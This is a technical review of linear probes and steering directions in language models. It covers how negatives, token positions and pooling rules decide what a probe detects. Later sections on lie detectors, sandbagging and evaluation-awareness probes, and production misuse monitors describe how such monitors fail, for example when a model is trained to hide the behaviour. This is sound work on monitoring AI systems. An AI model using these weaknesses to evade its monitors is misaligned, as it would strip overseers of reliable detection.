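*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared this method with probes on 29 grammatical tasks. One pair of inputs is "The author near the senators" ($b$), which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" ($s$), which should continue with "are". Arora and colleagues tested each direction $a$ by replacing the component along $a$ in the run on $b$ with the one from the run on $s$.

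Training a probe doesn't involve this swap. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $a$ to make the correct verb for $s$ as likely as possible after the swap:

$$\min_a \; -\sum \log \Pr(y_s \mid b, \text{ with the component along } a \text{ taken from } s)$$

Arora and colleagues trained every method on 400 examples per task and tested it on 100 others, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how much the swap changed the log odds between the two continuations. They took the largest effect across positions at each layer, then averaged these effects over layers and tasks.

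They also worried that distributed alignment search might be powerful enough to produce any output at all. So they adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, replacing continuations such as "is" and "are" with the irrelevant words "dog" and "give". Selectivity here is the effect on the real task minus the effect on this control. The results for the model with one billion parameters were as follows:

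| Direction from | Effect (log odds) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Mean difference | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

An effect of 3.66 multiplies the odds by about 39, and one of 10.74 by about 46,000. But at least two thirds of the larger effect must also have appeared when the method was trained to produce "dog" and "give". The probe had higher selectivity. Its selectivity can exceed its effect because the effect on the control can be negative, and because Arora and colleagues chose the best position separately for each measure. They conclude that access to the model's outputs during training explains much of the advantage of distributed alignment search.

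The method even had an effect in a newly initialised Pythia model with random weights. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) had already found this with a version of the method that learns how many directions to use. A random network has no mechanism for verb agreement, so the search must have found another route to the output, much like the dormant pathways described earlier. Training on the output is a very good way to find a direction that changes it, but for the same reason, success is weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

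Steering directions trained by gradient descent have the same requirement and the same weakness. ReFT-r1 is trained partly on texts that it should make the model more likely to write, and Khorasani and colleagues' method requires knowing in advance that "are" should become more likely relative to "is". The table lists what each approach uses to find its direction.

| Approach | Labels | Derivatives of later layers | Desired outputs |
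|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or mean difference | yes | no | no |
| Causal probe | yes | yes | no |
| Best direction in one context, $v^*$ | no | yes | list of tokens |
| Distributed alignment search | pairs that differ in one variable | yes | the correct answer after each swap |
| Gradient-trained steering | varies | yes | words or example texts |

One can gather information about outputs after training rather than in advance. For example, one can compute several directions from labels alone, try each on the model and keep the best, as Sadeghi and Becker did with directions ranging from the probe to the mean difference. The argument is right that labels don't determine an effective direction, but a few tests of the output after training can be enough to find one when the labels have already narrowed down the candidates.

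### A known site and a known answer

An intervention sometimes fails even though the experimenter knows both where to intervene and what the answer should be. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) studied a transformer with 25.7 million parameters, trained on synthetic data to answer questions about cause and effect. On new problems where a hidden common cause distorted the observed correlation, the model's answers followed the correlation, although a probe could decode the true causal structure.

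Xun first replaced the activations at the tokens that present the evidence with those from a matching run without the distortion. At the best site, in the model's middle layers, this removed on average 89% of the difference in behaviour between the two runs. The result comes from the 48 of 608 problems that met the selection criteria.

To do without the matching activations, Xun then tried simple pushes. The push was the average activation over the evidence tokens when the evidence was blanked out, minus their average when it was present. To measure bias, Xun fitted a line to the results:

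$$\text{model's estimate} = a \times \text{true effect} + b$$

A perfect model would have $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0. Xun had decided beforehand to count the push as successful if it reduced $b$ to 0.08 or less.

| Strength of push | Bias $b$ | Slope $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.824 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.677 |
| 1 | 0.264 | 0.572 |

Computing a separate direction for each problem was no better than using one fixed direction. At full strength, the bias and the slope both fell by about 31%. Xun interprets the falling bias as a partial success, but the same result would occur if the push made all of the model's estimates smaller without correcting the bias in particular.

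Xun's conclusion that no linear push at this site can succeed goes too far. Replacing an activation is the same as adding the difference between the new activation and the old one. The successful replacement was therefore an additive push, with a different vector at each token. The failed pushes averaged over tokens, had a strength of at most 1, and used directions that nobody had trained for their effect on the answer. The two experiments also used different problems and measures of success.

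To make the replacement work, Xun needed much more specific knowledge than a site and a target, namely the activations from a matching run for every problem. Someone who can produce that run hardly needs the intervention. The experimenter must also know when to intervene. In an earlier version of the experiment, a probe triggered the push on about 7% of the ordinary problems and on none of the 2,400 answers to problems where the push was needed.

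### Searching for an unknown feature

Someone might instead want to find a feature nobody has thought of, such as an unexpected reason a model refuses certain requests. They would have no labels for a probe, no hypothesis for distributed alignment search and no list of target tokens.

They could still calculate capacity, because $G_h$ requires only a text and the model. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions to which the next token is most sensitive in that text, and for each such direction $v$, $J_h v$ shows which tokens it promotes. One could look at those tokens and then try to name the feature. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which steers without labels, similarly measures changes in activations by the changes they cause in the output. One still has to choose how to measure changes in the output, which is a much weaker requirement than naming a target.

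But a direction with high capacity may not correspond to a single concept. It might promote a mixture of unrelated tokens, or stand for different things in different texts, since the sensitive directions change with context. A researcher would need to find a direction that has a similar effect in many texts and then test it on new ones.

Capacity also depends on how many tokens ahead one measures. Shafran and Geva counted effects on the next token and up to eight more, because the effects of their pushes shrank with distance for all the concepts they tested. A feature that affects only a decision hundreds of tokens later could have almost no capacity by this measure, so a search for high-capacity directions would probably miss it.

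## How do the negative examples decide what a probe finds?

A probe learns what distinguishes texts labeled positive from texts labeled negative, so the negatives narrow down the directions it might find as much as the positives do. Replacing the negatives can change the probe's direction even if every positive stays the same.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and 0 for English, and the second is 1 for text about cooking and 0 for news. We want to detect French recipes, so every positive example is at (1, 1). The mean difference depends on which texts serve as negatives:

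| Negatives | Their activation | Mean difference | What the probe detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | French and cooking, weighted equally |
| French news | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | cooking |
| English recipes | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | French |

All three probes separate their training data perfectly. Held-out accuracy can't distinguish them if the test set has the same contrast as the training set. On French recipes and English news, all three have an AUROC of 1, and more test examples of the same kind wouldn't change that. Testing on French recipes and French news would identify the probe for French, because it gives both the same score and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

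We could also train on all three kinds of negative in equal numbers. Their average is (0.33, 0.33), so the mean difference is (0.67, 0.67). This is the same direction as with English news alone, but the threshold is higher. Along (1, 1), French recipes score 2, French news and English recipes score 1, and English news scores 0. With English news as the only negatives, the halfway point is 1, and French news lies exactly on it. With the mixture, the average negative scores 0.67 and the halfway point is 1.33, so only French recipes pass.

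### Easy and hard negatives

English news is an easy negative for French recipes because it differs from them in both language and topic. A hard negative shares everything with the positives except the property of interest, as French news does if we want to detect cooking. Other tokens from the same text can also serve as hard negatives, but they have their own problems.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers to tell harmful requests from ordinary instructions, using the last layer's activation at the last token. Accuracy on held-out examples was at least 98.6%. They then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless without changing their grammar or length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy on these cleaned requests was between 8% and 37%, so the classifiers labelled most of them harmful. When GPT-4o also reworded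 the cleaned requests so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the harmful ones, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers also flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

The classifiers could also miss harmful requests. With Llama-3.1-70B, a classifier trained on forbidden questions as positive examples and ordinary instructions as negative ones was 99.4% accurate on held-out examples but recognised only 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. This is probably because most HarmBench requests are phrased as instructions, like the negative examples, rather than as questions.

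The experiments by Wang and colleagues support a conclusion about what a classifier learns from easy negatives, which is narrower than their claim that the model's representations mainly capture shallow patterns. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the same data, so a probe could succeed without any information about harm. Training with the cleaned requests as negatives would show whether the activations distinguish requests about bombs from requests about bread. They almost certainly do, since the words differ, so a test for information about harm would need even harder negatives, such as "How to defuse a bomb".

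### Truth and negation

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in truth probes, whose negatives are false statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on simple, nearly all affirmative statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). In LLaMA 30B, probes trained on other topics were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These probes were small non-linear networks, so the failure wasn't due to the limits of a linear classifier. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

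A probe that detected nothing relevant would be right about half the time, but these probes scored below 50% and tended to call true negated statements false. They would do so if they had learned, for example, to detect whether the things a sentence mentions belong together, as the earth, orbiting and the sun do whether or not the sentence contains "not".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximated the activation of a statement on topic $i$ as

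$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones.

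If the training data contain only affirmative statements, the mean difference is $2(t_G + t_P)$, and nothing in the data separates the two directions. Among negated statements, the true ones differ from the false ones by $2(t_G - t_P)$. The gap between their average scores is therefore

$$2(t_G + t_P)\cdot 2(t_G - t_P) = 4\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right)$$

A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, and if the two are equally long, it can't separate them. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$, so the probe's direction is $2t_G$.

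In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. Once the training data contained both kinds, the choice of method mattered little. On topics left out of training, logistic regression was 94.6% accurate, the mean difference 92.2%, and Bürger and colleagues' own method 93.9%. They used equal numbers of statements from each topic because topics have truth-related features of their own. After they removed both directions, another direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics.

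*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer and found that the relative size of $t_G$ and $t_P$ changes with depth. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers $t_G$ dominated. The formula therefore predicts that probes trained on affirmative statements rank negated ones backwards in early layers and correctly in the middle layers. The paper's logistic probes fit this prediction. Their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and they generalised well in the middle layers. On affirmative statements, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, so held-out accuracy did not reveal this difference between layers.

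Depth can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used the last layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which compares models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, proposes instead that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. However, it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a very low bar.

Changes other than negation can also break a truth probe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transfer well between most kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, but fail in some cases, such as on sycophantic lies. Training on all the domains together restored strong performance, so a direction that works across domains existed, but training on a single domain hadn't found it. Failed transfer between two probes therefore doesn't show that their tasks have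 no direction in common. This caution also applies to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which found that classifiers for whether a model's own answers are correct don't transfer between tasks.

### Lies and instructions

In lie-detection datasets, the honest and dishonest examples often differ in their prompts as well as their answers. Bürger and colleagues reported 93.8% accuracy on 104 replies in role-played scenarios, such as an estate agent answering questions about a house. But each scenario came in one version with an incentive to lie and one without, so a classifier could probably have predicted most of the labels from the prompts alone.

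von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight published linear probes that differ mainly in their training data. They had models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A good probe should rank the true answers above the persona's false ones. In the easier test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone reveals the label. In the harder test, both answers follow the persona's prompt.

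Another test checks whether a probe ranks a true answer that disobeys an instruction above a false answer that obeys it. For example, the model receives the question "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets, and the probe should rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for four of the published probes and, in the last row, for von Klinski and colleagues' own.

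| What differs between the classes in training | Own prompts | Persona's prompt for both | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true, affirmative or negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Whether a reply matches the information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest, before the same true facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instruction to be honest or deceptive, with the probe applied to the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
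| Whether a statement is true, including cases where the prompt demands the false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two probes whose training data contrasted instructions fell below chance when both answers followed the same prompt. The two trained on differences between the statements or replies themselves did not. In most training data, a truthful answer is also the answer a model would be expected to give, so the data don't separate truth from obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues separated them by adding yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. On these questions, even the probes trained on statements or replies ranked the obedient answer above the true one.

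As they acknowledge, it isn't surprising that their probe then passed the test of truth against obedience. The persona result is better evidence, although the false answer is again the one that follows the prompt. Training data also can't explain all the differences between probes. Another probe was trained on almost the same data as the one in the third row, but its direction was the main axis of variation among paired activations instead of one found by logistic regression. It scored 0.824 on the harder persona test, compared with 0.438 for the probe in the third row.

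### How many negatives?

Adding negatives of the same kind makes a probe's estimate of a direction more precise but doesn't change which direction it estimates. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) analysed probes that separate a fixed set of examples of a concept, such as striped objects, from $N$ random examples. Assuming that the direction found by logistic regression converges to a limit as $N$ grows, they proved that its variance around that limit falls as $1/N$. Their experiments on images, text and tables were consistent with this result.

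The constant $b$ has no such limit. It falls roughly as $-\log N$ because positives become a smaller share of the training data. Going from 100 to 10,000 negatives lowers $b$ by about 4.6, which makes the probe much less likely to classify anything as positive but doesn't affect the AUROC.

The direction a probe converges to as examples are added still depends on where the negatives come from. In the French recipe example, using a million English news articles as negatives would give a very precise estimate of (1, 1), but never (0, 1). Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that directions for the same concept can have a low cosine similarity if they come from different datasets.

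For the mean difference, one can calculate how much extra negatives help. With $n$ positives, $N$ negatives and a variance of $\sigma^2$ within each class, the estimate has a variance along each axis of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With three positives, going from three negatives to 1,000 cuts this from 0.67$\sigma^2$ to 0.33$\sigma^2$. Adding more negatives can't reduce it below 0.33$\sigma^2$, because that much comes from the positives. With 100 positives, going from 100 negatives to 1,000 only cuts it from 0.02$\sigma^2$ to 0.011$\sigma^2$, and the estimate was already precise.

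Someone monitoring an AI system for rare misbehaviour would have very few positive examples and thousands of negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam emails in Gemma-2-9B, using 1,750 negatives, and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B, using 340. They compared these with probes trained on equally small numbers of positives and negatives. For the linear probes, they gave the two classes equal total weight, so a handful of positives counted as much as all the negatives together.

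The table shows how much the extra negatives improved the five best types of probe on average. Recall is the share of positives that a probe detects when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives. The text messages are out-of-distribution test data for the email probes.

| Positives in training | Test | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| 1 to 10 | Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 |
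| 1 to 10 | Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| 50 to 150 | Spam emails | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| 50 to 150 | Dishonest answers | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| 50 to 150 | Spam text messages | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives clearly helped when positives were scarce, and the benefit for AUROC was almost gone by 50 positives, as the variance formula suggests. On text messages, the extra negatives lowered recall in both ranges. The changes are small, but we would expect them if more ordinary emails made the probes better specifically at separating spam from ordinary emails.

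Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more positives, starting from one to ten real ones. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing them tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they began to detect GPT-4o-mini's style. The negatives were all real emails, so the style appeared only in positives. Using GPT-4o-mini to write some of the negatives too might remove this cue.

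### Balancing the classes

If a probe might be relying on a property other than the intended one, researchers can choose training examples so that this property is equally common in both classes. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) did this unusually thoroughly in *Fresh in Memory*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in stages on questions and answers about people with made-up names. Linear probes could then distinguish first-stage names from last-stage names with about 90% accuracy, even for names the probes hadn't seen in training. But the model might be more confident about recent names, so the probes could be detecting confidence.

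Suppose the model has low confidence on 80 of 100 early names and 30 of 100 late ones. Guessing "early" when confidence is low and "late" otherwise would be right 75% of the time. If we keep 30 low-confidence and 20 high-confidence names from each group, the same rule is right only half the time, so a probe trained on these 100 names can't succeed by detecting confidence alone.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced six statistics of the activation, including its length and largest value. In a separate test, they balanced seven statistics of the model's output, such as the entropy of its next-token prediction, a measure of uncertainty. They matched combinations of values, not each statistic separately. With 15 ranges per statistic, six statistics give about 11.4 million combinations, while the probes had 12,800 training examples. Balancing discards the many examples that have no counterpart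 in the other class.

Balancing leaves less training data, which could itself lower accuracy, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared each balanced probe with one trained on equally many examples chosen at random. Balancing the activation statistics lowered accuracy more than random selection did at only two or three of the last ten token positions, and balancing the output statistics did so at two. They also sampled continuations of each text and balanced measures of the model's confidence in them. This lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most of the positions but left most of the signal intact. A stricter check would also have balanced the test examples, because differences in confidence could still help a probe classify them.

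The experiment's design is a stronger control than the balancing. The names were random, and the probes did no better than chance on a model without the fine-tuning or on one fine-tuned on all the data mixed together. So no property of the names could explain the result, including any nobody had thought of. Balancing was needed only to rule out side effects of the training order, such as differences in confidence.

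Researchers can't assign truth to ordinary sentences at random, so they have to balance the classes, and they can do this only for the confounds they have thought of. Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that could stand in for truth in a training set, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and can be easily verified online". Well-known misconceptions could help rule out the first. The second is much harder to separate from "true", because nobody can reliably label a true statement that can't be verified.

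Balancing can also remove part of what the probe is meant to find. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that their direction may reflect some notion of confidence in the model. If so, a drop in accuracy after balancing confidence wouldn't show that the original probe had found the wrong thing.

Tests for known confounds have the same limit. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific confounds, including truth against obedience. Yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers both followed the persona's prompt, so some other property must have reversed its scores. Von Klinski and colleagues expect their own probe to have undiscovered confounds too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested the same kind of probe and other detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The detectors had worked on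 lies induced by prompts, but every one that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models.

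## What goes wrong when a probe is trained on selected token positions?

A 500-token text gives a probe 500 activations at every layer, and researchers have to choose which to use. Many train on the last token alone, while others average over the whole text or keep only the highest score. The choice can go wrong in four ways. The chosen position may lack information about the property, the tokens there may reveal the label, the probe may fire for unrelated reasons at positions outside its training data, and the model may read the property from another position.

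### What a position can contain

An activation can't reflect later tokens, so some positions contain no information about the property. For example, the answers "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is London" have identical activations through "is", so no probe can tell them apart at those positions.

If we train on every token and give each one the label of its whole answer, many of the examples are uninformative. Suppose each answer has ten tokens, and the true and false versions differ only in the last two. Even a probe that perfectly separates true from false on those two tokens has an AUROC of only 0.68 across all tokens, because 64% of the true-false pairs compare two uninformative tokens.

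*Try training token-level probes*, an online write-up of a short experiment, gives an example of this problem. It trained probes on Qwen2.5-0.5B's activations to detect false answers. Probes trained on the last token or on the average over all tokens worked about equally well, but probes trained on every token, each given the label of its answer, worked badly. The answers came from another model, Claude. If Qwen had written them, its early activations might already have contained some information about the rest of the answer.

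*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules, which combine the activations or scores from a text into one. The rule that used only the first token had an average AUROC of 0.50 across 17 concepts and three models, because that token is the same start marker in every passage.

A probe trained only on the last token can miss information from earlier in the text, because that token's activation may not retain all of it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the earlier context in a single activation as compressed and filtered, and argues that pooling across positions recovers information that no single position retains.

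Researchers can also change what the last token's activations contain by adding a prompt. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) added a question after each passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained probes on the activations that followed. This improved classification on an earlier version of ChatGPT-4o, especially when training examples were scarce. But such a probe may largely be detecting the model's answer to the question, so it shows less about what the model represents when it isn't asked.

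### Tokens that give away the label

Suppose the honest answers in a dataset end with a full stop and the dishonest ones with a closing bracket. A last-token probe can then separate them perfectly by detecting the bracket. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a related problem with directions for steering between languages. Directions computed from the average over all tokens worked better than those computed from the last token, which the paper attributes to punctuation at the end of texts.

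Averaging over token positions doesn't help if the two classes of text differ in format throughout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined probes meant to show that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The probes responded mainly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise across free-form prompts.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell deductive, inductive and abductive tasks apart in Qwen3-14B. The probes were 100% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed information about the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. This is weaker evidence that the probes detected format than it seems, because each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset. Removing information about the source therefore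 also removes information about the label, whatever else the activations represent. A better test would present each kind of reasoning in several formats.

Sometimes the text states outright the property a probe is meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Removing tokens that reveal the behaviour, for example in system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

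The paper also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. Unlike filtering, this training changes the model as well as the text, so it may have contributed to the drop by altering the activations. The filtering results point in the same direction, though. A probe that relies on text describing the behaviour may still be a useful detector, but a classifier that reads only the text might do as well.

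Leaving a token's activations out of the pool doesn't remove all of its information, because attention has already copied some of it to later positions. Removing all of it requires deleting the token from the text and running the model again.

### Positions outside the training data

A probe trained at one position may rely on relationships that don't hold at others. In the earlier example of two correlated numbers, the best detector was (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second number removed most of the noise in the first. Suppose the numbers are correlated this way at the last token but uncorrelated at other tokens, with the same averages and variances.

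The subtraction now adds noise. The variance of the score within each class rises from 0.19 to 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.70, which is lower than the mean difference's 0.76. A threshold that flags 1% of negatives at the last token flags 23% at other positions. Adding more last-token examples wouldn't reveal the problem.

Sadeghi and Becker tested how well directions from the last token work on other tokens. They scored every token of each held-out answer or review and kept the highest score. In a separate test, they averaged the activations instead and recomputed the directions from those averages. The last two columns show how much each method changed the AUROC.

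| Concept | Model | AUROC, last token | Highest-scoring token | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

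Using the highest score made detection worse in all six cases. Some of the decline may come from picking the largest of many noisy scores rather than from the unfamiliar positions. Sadeghi and Becker never fitted a direction to the activations of all tokens, so the results don't show that a probe trained on every token would do worse. Averaging did slightly better than using the last token on sentiment, but none of those gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

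### Where the model reads the property

The position where a property is easiest to read may not be the one from which later layers take it. In the prompt "Anna's key is red. Ben's key is blue. Anna's key is", a probe might read the colour of Anna's key most easily at the first full stop, while attention fetches it directly from "red". Editing the activation at the full stop would then have no effect on the answer. Similarly, in Shafran and Geva's coloured boxes example, pushing the activation had more effect at the colour word than at the end.

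Gilg and colleagues found a similar difference for preferences in Gemma-3-27B. A probe trained on the average activation over a task's tokens predicted preferences less well than one trained on the marker that ends the user's message. Yet they gained almost complete control of the model's choices by steering the task tokens.

The activation at the marker also affects the model's choice, but part of its effect is to favour the task in a particular position, first or second, regardless of content. In one set of the swaps described earlier, between runs with the tasks in opposite orders, about 84% of choices reversed. When Gilg and colleagues copied the activation into a prompt with two unrelated tasks, about 31% still reversed. In a pilot, copying only the activation at the newline just after the marker had no effect, so even neighbouring positions can have very different effects on the choice.

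### Pooling and false alarms

With $n$ tokens and the constant $b$ left out, the four most common pooling rules are

$$s_{\text{last}} = w \cdot h_n \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j w \cdot h_j \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_j\, w \cdot h_j \qquad s_{\text{att}} = \sum_j a_j\,(w \cdot h_j)$$

In the attention rule, a second learned vector $q$ determines the weight of each token:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}$$

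If $q$ is zero, all tokens have the same weight and the rule reduces to the mean.

Averaging the activations and then scoring the result gives the same answer as averaging the scores, but the order matters when taking the maximum. For example, if two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the probe's direction is (1, 1), both tokens score 3, so the highest score is 3. Some researchers instead take the maximum of each coordinate across the tokens and then score the result. Here that gives (3, 3), which scores 6, although neither token does.

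Maximum pooling flags a text if any one of its tokens exceeds the threshold, so false alarms accumulate. Suppose that a probe wrongly flags 1% of clean tokens and that its errors are independent. The share of clean 500-token texts that it flags is then

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

or 99.3%. To flag only 1% of these texts, the probe could flag only about one clean token in 50,000. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to rise from 2.3 to 4.1 standard deviations above the clean average.

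Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, because those tokens share most of their context. Suppose the probe wrongly flags 1% of tokens, and its errors come in blocks of 50 tokens that are all right or all wrong. A text of 500 tokens would then have only ten chances of a false alarm, and the probe would flag 9.6% of clean texts. The per-token rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how often the probe flags clean texts, and one has to count false alarms on whole texts. These should be as long as the texts on which the probe will run. If errors were independent, a threshold that flags 1% of clean texts of 500 tokens would flag 18% of those with 10,000.

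Averaging reduces noise but also dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens. The next table compares the two rules on invented data. Scores on clean tokens are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and each threshold flags 1% of clean texts of the same length.

| Positive texts | Detected by mean | Detected by maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, 10 of them raised by 5 | 46% | nearly 100% |
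| 10,000 tokens, 10 of them raised by 5 | 3% | nearly 100% |
| 500 tokens, all raised by 0.2 | 98% | 2% |

Maximum pooling suits a property that appears strongly in a few words, while mean pooling suits one that is weakly present throughout the text. A last-token probe has only one chance of a false alarm per text, but it relies on attention to move information about the property to the last token.

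An attention probe can learn which tokens to weight, but its weights must add up to one. If $q \cdot h$ is 5 higher at one token than at all the others, that token gets 23% of the weight in a text of 500 tokens but only 1.5% in one of 10,000, so the probe can miss the feature in a long text. It can also give a false positive if an ordinary token in a long text happens to get a lot of weight and a high score.

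Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this second problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained attention probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the probes flagged too many harmless long texts. One of their remedies takes the highest score for each of several learned directions and adds these scores together. Another computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so that one stray token has less influence. Both were designed for long texts, but the researchers conclude that broad generalisation also requires varied training data.

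### Which pooling rule works best?

Published comparisons differ on which rule works best, which we'd expect if the best rule depends on how the property is spread over the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could have serious real-world consequences. They trained on synthetic conversations and tested on several out-of-distribution datasets. Attention, the mean, and an average weighted by the tokens' own scores worked best. Using only the last token consistently worked badly. Maximum pooling came close to the best rules on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words determine the label there, while the other datasets require more context.

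Tillman and Mossing found that their probes did much worse than last-token probes when they scaled every activation to the same length and took the mean. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) got the best results from the last token when detecting text about environmental matters, and from the maximum across tokens for social matters and corporate governance.

In a study of two small Gemma models, the research group EleutherAI found that the mean beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. An attention probe with eight sets of weights mostly matched or beat the mean on the first collection, but wasn't clearly better than the last token on the second. So although an attention probe can in principle put all its weight on the best position, it doesn't reliably learn to do so.

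In Agarwal's comparison, the average differences were small:

| Pooling rule | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best of the 19 rules | 0.780 |
| Mean | 0.770 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.502 |

These averages include several concepts that almost every rule detected well and five that none detected. On the concepts in between, the best rule scored 0.04 to 0.11 higher than using the last token.

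For four of the five undetected concepts, the average AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.41. Scores that far below 0.5 suggest that the probes tended to rank negative texts above positive ones, though Agarwal calls the scores near chance and concludes that the activations at the chosen layer lack the information. The negatives for these concepts were edited copies of the positives. If a positive was in the training data and its copy in the test data, the probe may have scored the copy as positive because the two texts were nearly identical.

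A 2026 experiment shows that even the effect of a change in format can depend on pooling. Probes were trained on honest and dishonest role-playing in Llama-3.2-3B and tested on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, some of which were sandbagged. Every answer was then replaced with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen option. The table gives the AUROC before and after the replacement.

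| Tokens averaged | Original answer | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

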